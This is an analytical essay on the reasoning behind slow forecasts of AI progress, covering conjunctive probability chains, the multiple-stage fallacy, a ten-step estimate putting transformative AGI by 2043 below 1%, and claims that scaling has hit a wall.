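# The assumptions behind confident predictions of slow AI progress and gradual adoption

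## What slow forecasts claim and how their assumptions can be counted

Forecasters disagree by decades about when artificial intelligence (AI) will transform the economy and society, and some doubt that it ever will. Fast forecasts put the transformation within about ten years, while slow ones put it decades away, either because AI will improve slowly or because firms, governments and households will take a long time to adopt it. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* gives an example of each. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI systems could amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly will by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, thinks the full automation of remote work is as likely to come before 2045 as after it.

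The standard for a slow forecast has changed. Helen Toner (2025), in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, recalls that it used to be bold to claim that anything like human-level AI might arrive before 2050. One 8,500-word post from 2016 argued for a chance of more than 10% by 2036. Erdil's forecast would have counted as fast by the standards of that time.

### Slow capabilities and slow impact

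The word "slow" covers two claims, and people can easily argue for one with evidence that is relevant only to the other. The first claim is that capabilities will advance slowly, and decades will pass before anyone builds a system that can do most of what people do. The second is that the impact will be slow even if capabilities advance fast, because diffusion takes time. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms, institutions and daily life, including the reorganisation it requires.

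The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a "normal technology", place diffusion last of three stages, after invention and innovation. In an example from Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, building the next large language model is invention, turning it into a better tool for legal research is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool in large numbers is diffusion. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan writes that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades".

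A person can accept one of these claims and reject the other. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord, a researcher at Oxford, compares a superintelligent system fresh from the data centre to an exceptionally bright graduate who still lacks practical experience, relationships and other people's trust. He thinks such a system might need six months to 20 years to reach senior-level competence, depending on the job. The distinction between capability and impact hardly matters if the delay is six months, but it accounts for most of the forecast if the delay is 20 years. So a higher score on a mathematics test is weak evidence about how soon hospitals will reorganise around AI, and a flat adoption figure is weak evidence about what the next model will be able to do.

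### How high the bar is

Forecasters also differ on what has to happen. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, is one that people use across most of the economy and that keeps improving. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) adds that such a technology has many spillover effects on the rest of the economy. Transformative AI, in the sense most relevant here, is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

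That is a much higher bar. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which has used "transformative AI" in roughly this sense since 2016, reports that most people who encounter its definition think it means something far smaller, perhaps because of talk of a "fourth industrial revolution". On its chart of six measures of human empowerment and well-being, the change that followed the first Industrial Revolution was far larger than the effect of the Black Death or either world war. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, however, use "transformative AI" for change on the scale of electricity, and "radically transformative AI" for change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Two people who expect the same future can therefore disagree about whether transformative AI is coming.

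Strong AGI (artificial general intelligence) is defined by what a system can do, whereas transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which Narayanan and Kapoor wrote with the team behind AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress, defines strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything a top human can do, as well or better, faster and more cheaply. Both teams accept that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived and went into use within a decade. Other writers use different criteria. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, uses AI's ability to automate all the human work needed to speed up science and technology (Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*). Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang (2023), in The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really,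 really hard to achieve*, use economic growth. They point out that trend growth per person in the world's leading economy has never exceeded 3% a year, even with the arrival of steam, electricity and computers.

| Who | What has to happen | Stated date |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution becomes more or less inevitable | At least 10% by 2036 |
| Karnofsky | AI automates the work behind scientific and technological advance | More than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 |
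| AI 2027 team, in Asterisk | Strong AGI | Medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035 |
| Ord | AI that could take over the world and at least double the pace of science | Median 2038 |
| Erdil, in Forethought | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |
| Ramani and Wang | Growth accelerates well past its historical ceiling | None |

The dates in the last column measure different things, so averaging them would be a mistake. Open Philanthropy's date, the oddest of them, is for when the change becomes locked in, as the Industrial Revolution perhaps was by 1810, when most of its effects were still to come. That forecast could come true while ordinary life looks much as it did before.

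### Why every extra step costs something

Most forecasts are chains: one thing has to happen, and then another. The arithmetic of chains runs on conditional probability, the probability of one thing given that another is true. For two steps,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A),

where P(B | A) is the probability of B if A is true. No probability exceeds 1, so a further step can lower the total or leave it alone, but never raise it.

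Karnofsky's own forecast shows how quickly the probability falls when a forecast depends on several claims. He gives transformative AI about a two-thirds chance of arriving this century. If it arrives, he sees at least a 50% chance that humans as we know them soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happens too, he sees at least a 50% chance that whatever has replaced them can build a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation. Multiplying these gives at least about a 17% chance that all three happen.

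When a forecast multiplies the probabilities of several steps, each probability should assume that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose two steps each seem 50% likely. If they are independent, the chance that both succeed is 25%. If success at the first would raise the second to 90%, the chance is 45%. A forecaster who ignores this connection will get an estimate that is far too low. Long chains magnify such errors. Ten steps at 80% each give 11%, and ten at 63% give 1%. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) reaches its figure by multiplying ten steps, and critics of such estimates speak of a "multiple-stage fallacy".

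The best logical argument for slow forecasts is that one lasting obstacle is enough to make them right, while a fast forecast needs every step to succeed. Ramani and Wang, who make this argument more clearly than most, list hurdles that include clumsy robots, limited training data, regulation and the unwritten know-how of experts. They insist on considering the hurdles together, since solving only some of them may not be enough. If four independent hurdles each have a 70% chance of being overcome in time, the chance of overcoming all four is only 24%. A forecaster can therefore be fairly sure that something will get in the way without being sure of any particular obstacle.

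The logic is sound, but it assumes that each hurdle has a 30% chance of holding, and that figure needs an argument too.

### What an obstacle needs

Ramani and Wang observe that the hardest "easy" problems for robots, such as tying one's shoelaces, remain unsolved, and they think it highly unlikely that growth could greatly accelerate without progress in handling the physical world. Someone who concludes that poor dexterity will hold back transformative AI until 2045 is making four assumptions. The first is that the obstacle is real, meaning that robots are clumsy in general and not just in the laboratories that have tried. The second is that transformation requires dexterous machines. The third is that nobody will solve the problem before 2045. The fourth is that there is no way around it, such as using purpose-built machinery that doesn't need hands or having people do the manual work under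 an AI system's direction.

Arguments about obstacles to AI progress usually focus on showing that the obstacles are real. "We may not need to solve some or even all of these open problems", Ramani and Wang acknowledge, but they still list the problems as bottlenecks because nobody can definitively dismiss them. That is a low standard, since being unable to rule out an obstacle doesn't establish how likely it is to slow progress.

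The two sides often disagree about whether anyone will remove an obstacle in time. *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that researchers will probably overcome whatever obstacles are left, because they are good at it and there are far more of them than in 2012. AI systems struggled to play Pokémon in July 2025, but in 2019 they had struggled to talk coherently, and success at that was less than twenty years away. Ramani and Wang cite a record that points the other way. Of 31 predictions industry insiders had made about self-driving cars since 1960, all 27 that had come due by 2023 were wrong. Since both records are real, a forecaster has to show whether the obstacle at hand is more like coherent speech or more like driving.

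Now for some numbers. They are illustrative only and estimate nothing about AI. Let there be four obstacles, each resting on the four premises above, and let every premise be 80% likely. Then one obstacle holds with probability

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41.

Someone who finds every premise convincing should still bet against any single obstacle. But the slow side needs just one of the four. If they are independent, at least one holds with probability

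1 − (1 − 0.41)⁴ = 0.88.

So the slow side's point survives, and fairly comfortably.

The case for slow progress is weaker if the obstacles share premises. Suppose all four depend on the premise that AI will not soon do most of the work of AI research and so clear the remaining hurdles itself. (Ramani and Wang say the most common reply to their essay is that it will.) If the shared premise is false, which has a 20% chance, all four obstacles fail. If it is true, each obstacle rests on its three other premises, and at least one of the four holds with probability 0.94. The total is 0.8 × 0.94, or 0.75. With two shared premises it drops to 0.63. With all four shared, the obstacles amount to one, and the probability is back at 0.41. Lower confidence in the premises also weakens the case. At 60% per premise, with everything independent, the chance that at least one obstacle holds is only 0.43.

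People who expect AI to advance fast can make the same mistake. *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, challenges the claim that many separate paths lead to an intelligence explosion, a runaway loop in which AI improves itself. Its example is a shopper called Mary, who will go to the supermarket if she is hungry or thirsty, or needs a coffee machine. Having several possible reasons makes the trip seem more likely, but she also needs money and the shop has to be open, however many reasons she has.

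One commenter objected that the contrast is false because anyone can rewrite a list of "ands" as a list of "ors". This is right. In the example of the four obstacles, the 0.12 probability that all four give way is 1 minus the 0.88 probability that at least one holds. The post also quotes Karnofsky's 2011 remark that one can rephrase any prediction to sound like a product of endlessly many conditions. A long list of steps or obstacles therefore proves little without estimates of how likely each item is and which items are correlated.

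A slow forecast also requires obstacles to last for decades, whereas twelve years is enough to make a fast forecast wrong. Ord's median of 2038 falls between fast and slow forecasts.

### When the argument itself is wrong

All these sums assume that the argument behind them is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what follows if it may not be. Their subject was catastrophic risk, in particular the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. Write X for the event and A for "the argument is sound". Then

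P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A),

where ¬A means that the argument has a flaw. A report supplies only P(X | A). Suppose a report puts a catastrophe at one in a billion, the chance of a flaw in its reasoning is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is also one in a thousand. The true figure is then just over one in a million, a thousand times what the report claimed, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error.

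The correction matters most for extreme probabilities. Suppose a forecast of transformative AI by some date has a 10% chance of resting on a bad argument, and that the chance of transformative AI would be 30% if the argument were bad (these numbers are also invented). A forecast of 1% then becomes 3.9%, almost four times as high, while a forecast of 40% becomes 39%. A forecast of 99% falls to about 92%. Added uncertainty could push a middling estimate either way, as Ord and colleagues grant, but an estimate close to zero has almost no room to fall.

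Retraction rates offer a rough check on whether a 10% chance of a serious flaw is too high. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model on which journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all of them got the scrutiny of the top tier, and they treat retractions as a lower bound on serious flaws. Longer arguments are more likely to contain a flaw. One collider safety analysis needed around 30 steps, and an error rate of one in ten thousand per step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere, far above the risk of less than two in a billion that the analysis reported. Forecasts about the economy of the 2040s are surely less reliable than particle physics. A second argument that reaches the same conclusion independently helps, since both would then have to fail, but it helps much less if the two arguments share a premise.

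### Questions to put to a forecast

The questions that follow from all this are the same for a slow forecast and a fast one.

1. What does it predict, and by when? "Transformative" may mean as big as the internet or as big as the Industrial Revolution, and the date may belong to a system in a laboratory or to a change in the economy.
2. Which premises does the forecaster state?
3. Which are hidden, in the sense that the argument fails without them but nobody has written them down? With obstacles, these are often that the obstacle will last and that there is no way round it.
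4. What evidence does each premise have of its own? Strong evidence that an obstacle exists today does not carry over to how long it will last.
5. Which premises depend on each other? Five arguments that all assume AI cannot speed up its own development are closer to one argument than to five.
6. What observation would show a premise false? "Robots will not be able to tie shoelaces in 2035" can fail on a known date. "AI does not really understand" cannot fail until somebody names a test.

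## A ten-step estimate that put transformative AI by 2043 below 1%

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* gives a probability for every premise, which few slow forecasts do, so a reader who rejects the conclusion can find the premise they dispute. Ari Allyn-Feuer, who directs AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI with a doctorate in applied physics, wrote it in 2023 for an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy. The judges had put the chance of AGI by 2043 between 10% and 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders arrived at 0.4%, though their method gives 41% for 2100 and they are not sceptics about AI in general.

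### What would have to exist by 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable human work for $25 an hour or less, and require it to be in use at scale by 2043. The $25 has to cover running the system, a share of the cost of training it, and a robot body where the job needs one. They meant the figure to be generous, since about 90% of the world's workers earn less.

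This definition excludes some AI that many people would say had transformed the world. An AI as intelligent as any person, which advised governments and wrote best-selling books, would not count if it cost too much to run. Robots that could do most manual jobs would not count if they cost more than low-paid workers. It would therefore be a mistake to quote the 0.4% as the chance that AI changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

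Each probability in the table assumes that all the steps above it have succeeded. The third column is the running product of the 2043 figures.

| Step | By 2043 | Running product | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% | 85% |
| AGI learns faster than humans do | 40% | 24% | Not needed |
| Running a human-equivalent AGI costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% | 75% |
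| Cheap, capable robots exist at scale | 60% | 2.3% | 90% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% | 1.1% | 99% |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.7% | 90% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% | 95% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.5% | 90% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.4% | 95% |
| A severe depression does not derail progress | 95% | 0.4% | 98% |

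The last five rows make little difference. Without any of them the total would still be only 1.1%.

### Why three of the steps are so low

The lowest figure, 16%, is for the cost of inference, which means running a model after training. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders start from the researcher Ajeya Cotra's assumption that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. They multiply this by roughly a thousand, because one study needed about 1,000 artificial neurons to imitate a single real one, and by another hundred, because neurons also compute between firings. That gives 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. On Nvidia's H100 chips, at an optimistic $2.50 an hour each, this much computation would have cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour in 2023. The cost has to fall by a factor of about 100,000 to get below $25 an hour.

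Better chips can supply some of that. The computation that a dollar buys had been growing by about 27% a year, a rate that would multiply it by 38 in fifteen years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think a tenfold gain is almost certain and put the chance of a hundredfold gain at 48%. The rest has to come from software that needs less computation than a brain does. They admit they don't know how much it will need, so they spread their probability evenly over ten cases, from a hundred-thousandth of a brain or less to 100,000 brains or more. Combining the hardware and software cases gives the 16%.

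The calculation is rather coarse, because neighbouring cases differ by a factor of ten. Combinations with a total probability of almost 10% cost exactly $25 an hour, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders count them as failures. That is defensible, since the $25 also has to cover training and robots, but counting them as successes would raise the step's probability from 16% to about 25%.

The 40% probability for fast learning is based on how people acquire skills. Someone training for complex work spends 20 to 30 years learning by trial and error, and a faster computer does not shorten the wait for each result. An AI chef that learns from each soufflé it bakes will need as long as a human chef to bake a hundred. If machines that learned at a human pace appeared just before 2043, AI chemists and lawyers would not be ready until about 2073. Realistic simulations, huge collections of recordings of people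 at work, or many copies of a system that pool what they learn might speed this up. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubt that any of these could cover nearly every job by 2043.

For chips and power, they again assume very little about how much AGI would need. They give equal weight to seven cases, ranging from under 100,000 silicon wafers (the discs from which manufacturers cut chips) to over a billion, each paired with a number of large power plants. They give industry a 98% chance of meeting the smallest case, a 34% chance of supplying 10 million wafers and 100 plants, and a chance below 1% at a billion wafers. The average across the seven cases is 46%.

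That average does not fit well with the 16%. Nearly two-thirds of the 16% comes from the case in which AGI needs a hundred-thousandth of a brain's computation or less. So if AGI turns out to be cheap to run, running it probably takes few chips, although training it could still take many. The seven cases should then not be equally likely. Keeping only the four smallest would raise the step from 46% to 79%, but the total would still be only 0.7%.

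### How far the total moves

No single correction brings the estimate close to the judges' range. The total would rise to 2.5% if cheap inference were certain, and to 0.7% if robots turned out to be unnecessary. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invite readers to try their own numbers. In an extreme example they describe, doubling every hardware and software probability, up to a limit of 100%, and ruling out deliberate slowdowns by people or AI raises the total to about 14%.

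Raising all the figures together has a much larger effect. Ten steps at 90% each give a combined probability of 35%. A critic's case would therefore hold if most of the figures were moderately too low, even if none was badly wrong.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders offer the 2100 column as a check against bias in the method. The extra decades remove the need for fast learning and give time to recover from a war or a depression, and the same steps then multiply to 41%. This shows that the method can yield a high number, but not that the 2043 figures are right, because someone could set every probability too low for a near date and still give high ones for a distant date.

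If there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 30% chance of transformative AGI if it is (the same invented figures as before), the estimate rises from 0.4% to about 3.4%.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, thinks forecasts like this make a predictable error he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. A forecaster lists many stages that an event has to pass, gives each a middling probability and multiplies them into a tiny number. He says forecasters don't update enough on the earlier stages when they judge the later ones, ignore other routes to the same outcome, and are reluctant to give any stage a very high probability, even when it deserves one. The forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* explains that, with enough stages, slight underestimates compound into a massive one,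 and the argument still looks convincing because people find middling probabilities reasonable.

His main example is Donald Trump's first campaign. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, as Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out, while prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so Silver should have given Trump a higher chance at the later ones.

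Arbital acknowledges that Silver may have been right to think the nomination unlikely in advance. Using the market's 75% for the last two stages combined, and leaving the first four at 50% each, raises the original forecast from 1.6% to only 4.7%.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is misleading only if one of the steps is optional, or if the forecaster judged a step without really imagining that the earlier ones had already happened. A critic therefore has to identify the optional step or the badly judged probability, because having many steps doesn't by itself make the argument a fallacy.

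Conditioning each step on the success of the earlier ones can change an estimate a lot. In an invented example, AI is either easy, with a 95% chance of success at each of ten steps, or hard, with a 45% chance at each, and a forecaster thinks the two equally likely. The average chance per step is 70%, and ten steps at 70% give 2.8%. The correct answer is 30%, because all ten steps would succeed about 60% of the time if AI is easy and almost never if it is hard. Each success is evidence that AI is easy, so after nine successes the forecaster should give the tenth step almost a 95% chance.

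Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discuss the Silver case and deny making the same errors. They say that their steps do not depend on any particular algorithm and that their probabilities take the earlier steps into account. For instance, they expect that in a world on course for AGI, companies would build chip factories far faster than today, while governments would regulate more heavily and rival powers would be more likely to go to war.

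Yudkowsky's complaint about high probabilities could still be made against them, though. They find it hard to go as high as 80% for algorithms, above 80% for avoiding war, or above 90% for avoiding pandemics. One of their stated principles is to avoid extreme confidence, but applying it to each step separately leaves them 99.6% confident that at least one step will fail.

In an appendix, "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" argues that its 0.4% estimate may be less extreme than it seems. It lists 22 ways the next two decades might go, only two of which contain transformative AGI, so a neutral starting guess might be 9%. It also acknowledges that a list with 20 transformative futures and two others would give 91%, so the exercise mostly shows that the starting guess depends on which futures are listed.

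### Disputes over particular steps

The most useful criticism of the paper concerned what the individual steps mean. One objection was that the 60% for algorithms is hard to interpret. If it already allows for the practical difficulty of making AI work, the later steps on learning speed and cost count that difficulty again. Sanders answered that the 60% is the chance of having algorithms that can learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computation. He thought higher figures were reasonable but could not justify anything close to 100%. His answer doesn't quite remove the problem, because an algorithm that learns in a realistic amount of time already partly meets the requirement of the next step.

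On learning speed, critics pointed out that developers can run tens of thousands of copies of a system at once and combine what they learn. Existing training methods do this. The critics also doubted that AI would have to master physical jobs first, since a system that had learned to do research on a computer could help automate everything else. Sanders agreed that slow learning would not be an obstacle if AGI already existed, but said it would be one if AGI arrived in 2038 and had four years to learn almost every job.

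The main question is how much of that learning requires contact with the real world. Sanders's example was driving. A company can simulate a billion miles, but simulations are imperfect, and firms still spend heavily on fleets and human supervisors. The example fits jobs where mistakes have serious consequences and a computer can't easily check the result, but it is much weaker for programming and mathematics, where a computer often can. Sanders said he was open to raising the 40%, and that his co-author was more pessimistic.

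The 16% drew the sharpest disagreement. If imitating a brain takes as much computation as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders believe, then matching human vision should need millions of times more computation than anyone has ever used, yet AI already equals people on many measurable tests of perception. By the same logic, GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, should have behaved like a brain with about a thousand neurons. Sanders rejected that implication, saying he had never claimed that AI has to simulate neurons or that it cannot do better than a brain. The even spread of cases supports him, because half of it lies at or below one brain's worth of computation. But the spread is still centred on the brain, and AI's results on tests of perception are a reason to centre it lower.

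A more general complaint was that success in one area can make up for disappointment in another. Suppose an outcome depends on the sum of five quantities, each as likely to fall above its average as below it. The sum has a 50% chance of exceeding its own average, but requiring all five quantities to exceed theirs would put the chance at 1 in 32. The criticism applies between steps, because software far more efficient than a brain would also reduce the need for chip factories and power plants. It does not apply within the inference step, which already allows better software to compensate for weak chips.

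Sanders replied that the probabilities are conditional and that some would be far lower without the conditioning. He added that the low final estimate reflected uncertainty about the future, and that his critics were the confident ones because they treated good algorithms and rapid self-improvement as very likely. He has a point about self-improvement, which needs its own evidence. His point about uncertainty is weaker, because a forecaster who is unsure whether AI is easy or hard, as in the invented example above, should arrive at a probability well above the product of ten middling numbers.

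### What can be checked in 2026

About a sixth of the forecast's twenty years has passed, but that resolves little of the uncertainty in several steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40%, mostly because of Taiwan, and gave such a war a 75% chance of delaying AGI past the deadline. China has not invaded Taiwan since they wrote. If the risk is spread evenly over the years, the chance of avoiding a delay from war rises from 70% to about 74%, which barely changes the overall estimate.

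The cost of running AI is easier to track. If the computation a dollar buys grew 27% a year, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took as the trend, it would be a little more than twice as much in late 2026 as in mid-2023. By their estimate, as much computation as a human brain performs would still cost over $100,000 an hour. But customers pay for results, and the price of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen much faster than the price of computation. Developers keep finding ways to get the same results from smaller models.

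This is evidence for the lower half of the spread, where AGI needs less computation than a brain. It is limited because the price falls are for things AI can already do, while the 16% is for a system that can do nearly everything. Even ruling out all cases where AGI needs more computation than a brain would only raise the 16% to 31%, and the total to 0.8%.

AI companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word, but an employer cares about the price of a finished job. That is the price per token, times the number of tokens in each attempt, divided by the share of attempts that succeed. The two prices can fall at different rates. Suppose tokens become 90% cheaper, but a new system uses twenty times as many per attempt because it reasons at length and checks its work. Each attempt then costs twice as much. If the success rate also rises from 25% to 75%, the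 price of a finished job falls by only a third.

The two prices have diverged in practice because newer systems often write long chains of reasoning, or take many separate actions, before they deliver a result. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this problem, estimating that a system making a thousand requests a second to plan and review its own ideas could easily cost more than $100,000 an hour. A single request to GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, cost at most about $2.

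The estimate's $25 limit is a price for completed work. It has to cover failed attempts and the wages of anyone who has to check the output, so falling token prices alone can't meet it.

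## The claim that scaling has hit a wall

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders base their doubt on ten steps. A more common argument for slow progress relies on the single claim that bigger training runs no longer make AI much better. Critics have claimed this at least three times since 2022, each time with some real evidence, but the best systems have kept improving.

### What a scaling law predicts

Developers begin a language model with pretraining, in which a neural network processes an enormous amount of text and adjusts itself to predict the next word. The lower the probability it gave to the words that really came next, the higher its prediction error. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and his collaborators at OpenAI found that this error falls along a smooth curve as the network, the data and the computation grow. For computation the curve was roughly

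L = k × C^(−0.05),

where L is the error, C is the computation used in training and k is a constant. This is a power law, which means that multiplying C by a given number always cuts L by the same percentage. Here ten times the computation cuts the error by about 11%, whatever the starting point. Suppose the first model costs $10 million to train and the price of computation stays the same.

| Computation (first model = 1) | Cost of training | Error (first model = 100) |
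|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | 100 |
| 10 | $100 million | 89 |
| 100 | $1 billion | 79 |
| 1,000 | $10 billion | 71 |

The first 11% cut in error costs an extra $90 million, and the third costs an extra $9 billion. Halving the error would take about a million times the original computation.

So the law has predicted diminishing returns from the start. A developer who spends ten times as much and gets a slightly better predictor has confirmed it. A wall would be something worse, an error that stopped falling even as fast as the curve says it should. (Later versions of the law add a floor, since some of what people write is unpredictable, and the curve flattens as it gets near.)

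### Three announcements of a wall

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the phrase famous in his 2022 Nautilus article *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He pointed out that scaling laws are observations, not laws of nature, so they may stop holding, as Moore's law for computer chips arguably did. He also argued that predicting words is not the same as understanding them. He cited research in which models larger than GPT-3 had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and a Google paper that found bigger models were more fluent but no more trustworthy. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had given GPT-3 a story about a person who accidentally adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, and GPT-3 continued the story with the person drinking the juice and dying.

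Marcus had written in an earlier paper that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall", and he traced the idea back to 2012.

A year after the essay, OpenAI released GPT-4, which was much better at this kind of everyday reasoning. Marcus later told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that the essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to AGI. GPT-4 doesn't refute that. But the claim that scaling alone won't reach AGI is a weak basis for forecasting slow progress, because it is compatible with rapid improvement every year and with some other method reaching AGI soon.

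The second episode came in November 2024. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Most of this information came from unnamed employees, but Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. He was in a good position to know, but he was also running a new company that promised a different approach.

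OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, so outsiders could check the reports about it. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, eight points above OpenAI's GPT-4o of three months earlier and slightly above the trend for models of its type, so pretraining was still working. The reports were about right on pretraining but a poor guide to how AI would progress next, since OpenAI's o1, built by a different method and released two months before GPT-4.5, had scored 142.7.

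OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after more than two years of anticipation. Many users found it only a little better than what they already had, and Marcus and others took this as proof that scaling had failed. GPT-5 was a very large improvement on GPT-4, scoring 24 points higher on the ECI, but it scored just 2.5 points above o3-pro, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Its score falls almost exactly on the trend line that Epoch AI later fitted, although GPT-5 was one of the models used to fit that line. GPT-5 was also not a test of a bigger training run, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less computation for it than for GPT-4.5.

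### How Marcus's predictions did

Looking back on 2025, Marcus counted sixteen of his seventeen "high confidence" predictions as correct. Other people's evidence supports him on some important ones. Nobody built AGI in 2025. Zvi reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that even in late 2026, the business professor Ethan Mollick called Anthropic's newest model only "almost" AGI. Marcus was also right that GPT-5 would not end hallucination, the habit of stating falsehoods with confidence. A year later Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, measured how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined to answer. The rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, which is a big improvement but still a lot of hallucination.

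He also writes in his summary of 2025 that many would agree scaling has reached diminishing returns. Many people may hold that view, but it fits the ECI badly, because the best score rose by about 12 points during 2025, roughly double the yearly pace of the models that relied on pretraining.

Marcus predicted that there would be no AGI in 2026 or 2027, that household robots would be mostly demonstrations in 2026, and that people would remember 2025 as the peak of a bubble. The first prediction had held as of November 2026. The third is hard to score because he allowed that valuations might rise before they fell.

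A prediction that AGI will not arrive within a year or two is easy to get right. Someone who expects slow progress and someone who expects AGI in 2032 would both have made it, so Marcus's good record on such questions is weak evidence about the 2040s.

### What has to be true

The claim that scaling has hit a wall covers two arguments, one about returns and one about resources. The first assumes both that smaller reductions in prediction error mean smaller gains in useful ability and that pretraining is the only thing developers can scale. The second requires only that either computation stops growing or investors stop paying for it.

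The scaling law forecasts a model's average error over all the words in a text, most of which are easy to predict. Whether the last number in a long calculation is right hardly affects that average, but it determines whether the answer is useful. A small fall in error can therefore come with a large gain in ability, or with no gain, as in the Google paper that Marcus cited, where fluency improved but trustworthiness did not. Because the scaling law doesn't forecast whether usefulness will rise or stall, an argument that progress will stall needs evidence beyond the error curve.

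**Other things to scale.** This premise has failed, at least for now. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. Models trained this way learn to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Developers can then also scale the computation spent on reinforcement learning and on each answer (inference).

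Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek provide something close to a controlled experiment on the effect of reasoning training. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and, less than four weeks later, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the same pretrained network. V3 scores 133.1 on the ECI and R1 scores 139.7. DeepSeek put the cost of the extra training at about $300,000, on top of nearly $6 million for V3.

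Epoch AI finds that, over a longer period, the best score among non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year, so pretraining had been adding about as much in a year as R1 gained in a month. After the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the best score rose by 14 points a year.

It is less clear how much of the faster pace is due to reasoning. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before any reasoning model was on sale. Companies also kept improving pretraining. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and gives no way to separate their contributions.

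The pace has held up. Epoch AI's trend, fitted to models released up to June 2026, implied a score of about 168 in early November, with a 90% range of 164 to 174. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Zvi reports that it scored 173.4, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon second at 169.8. Fable's score is close to the top of the range and almost five months ahead of the trend.

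A couple of months without a record is very weak evidence that scaling has hit a wall. Between 9 June and mid-August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and several Chinese companies all released new models, but none of them beat Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5 in Epoch AI's data. By August the record was two points behind the trend, and gaps of this size are normal.

The ECI has weaknesses that favour the optimists. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and tests with checkable answers are also the easiest to put in an index. Some tests also contain mistakes. Epoch AI had to correct errors in 42% of the problems in its own FrontierMath, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, though the ranking of models stayed much the same. The gains are also uneven. Zvi lists a test of legal work on which Claude Fable 5.2 moved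 only from 6.4% to 7.2%, and a strict test of computer use on which it moved from 53% to 55%. These results support the criticism that progress is patchier than the index suggests, but they don't show that scaling has hit a wall.

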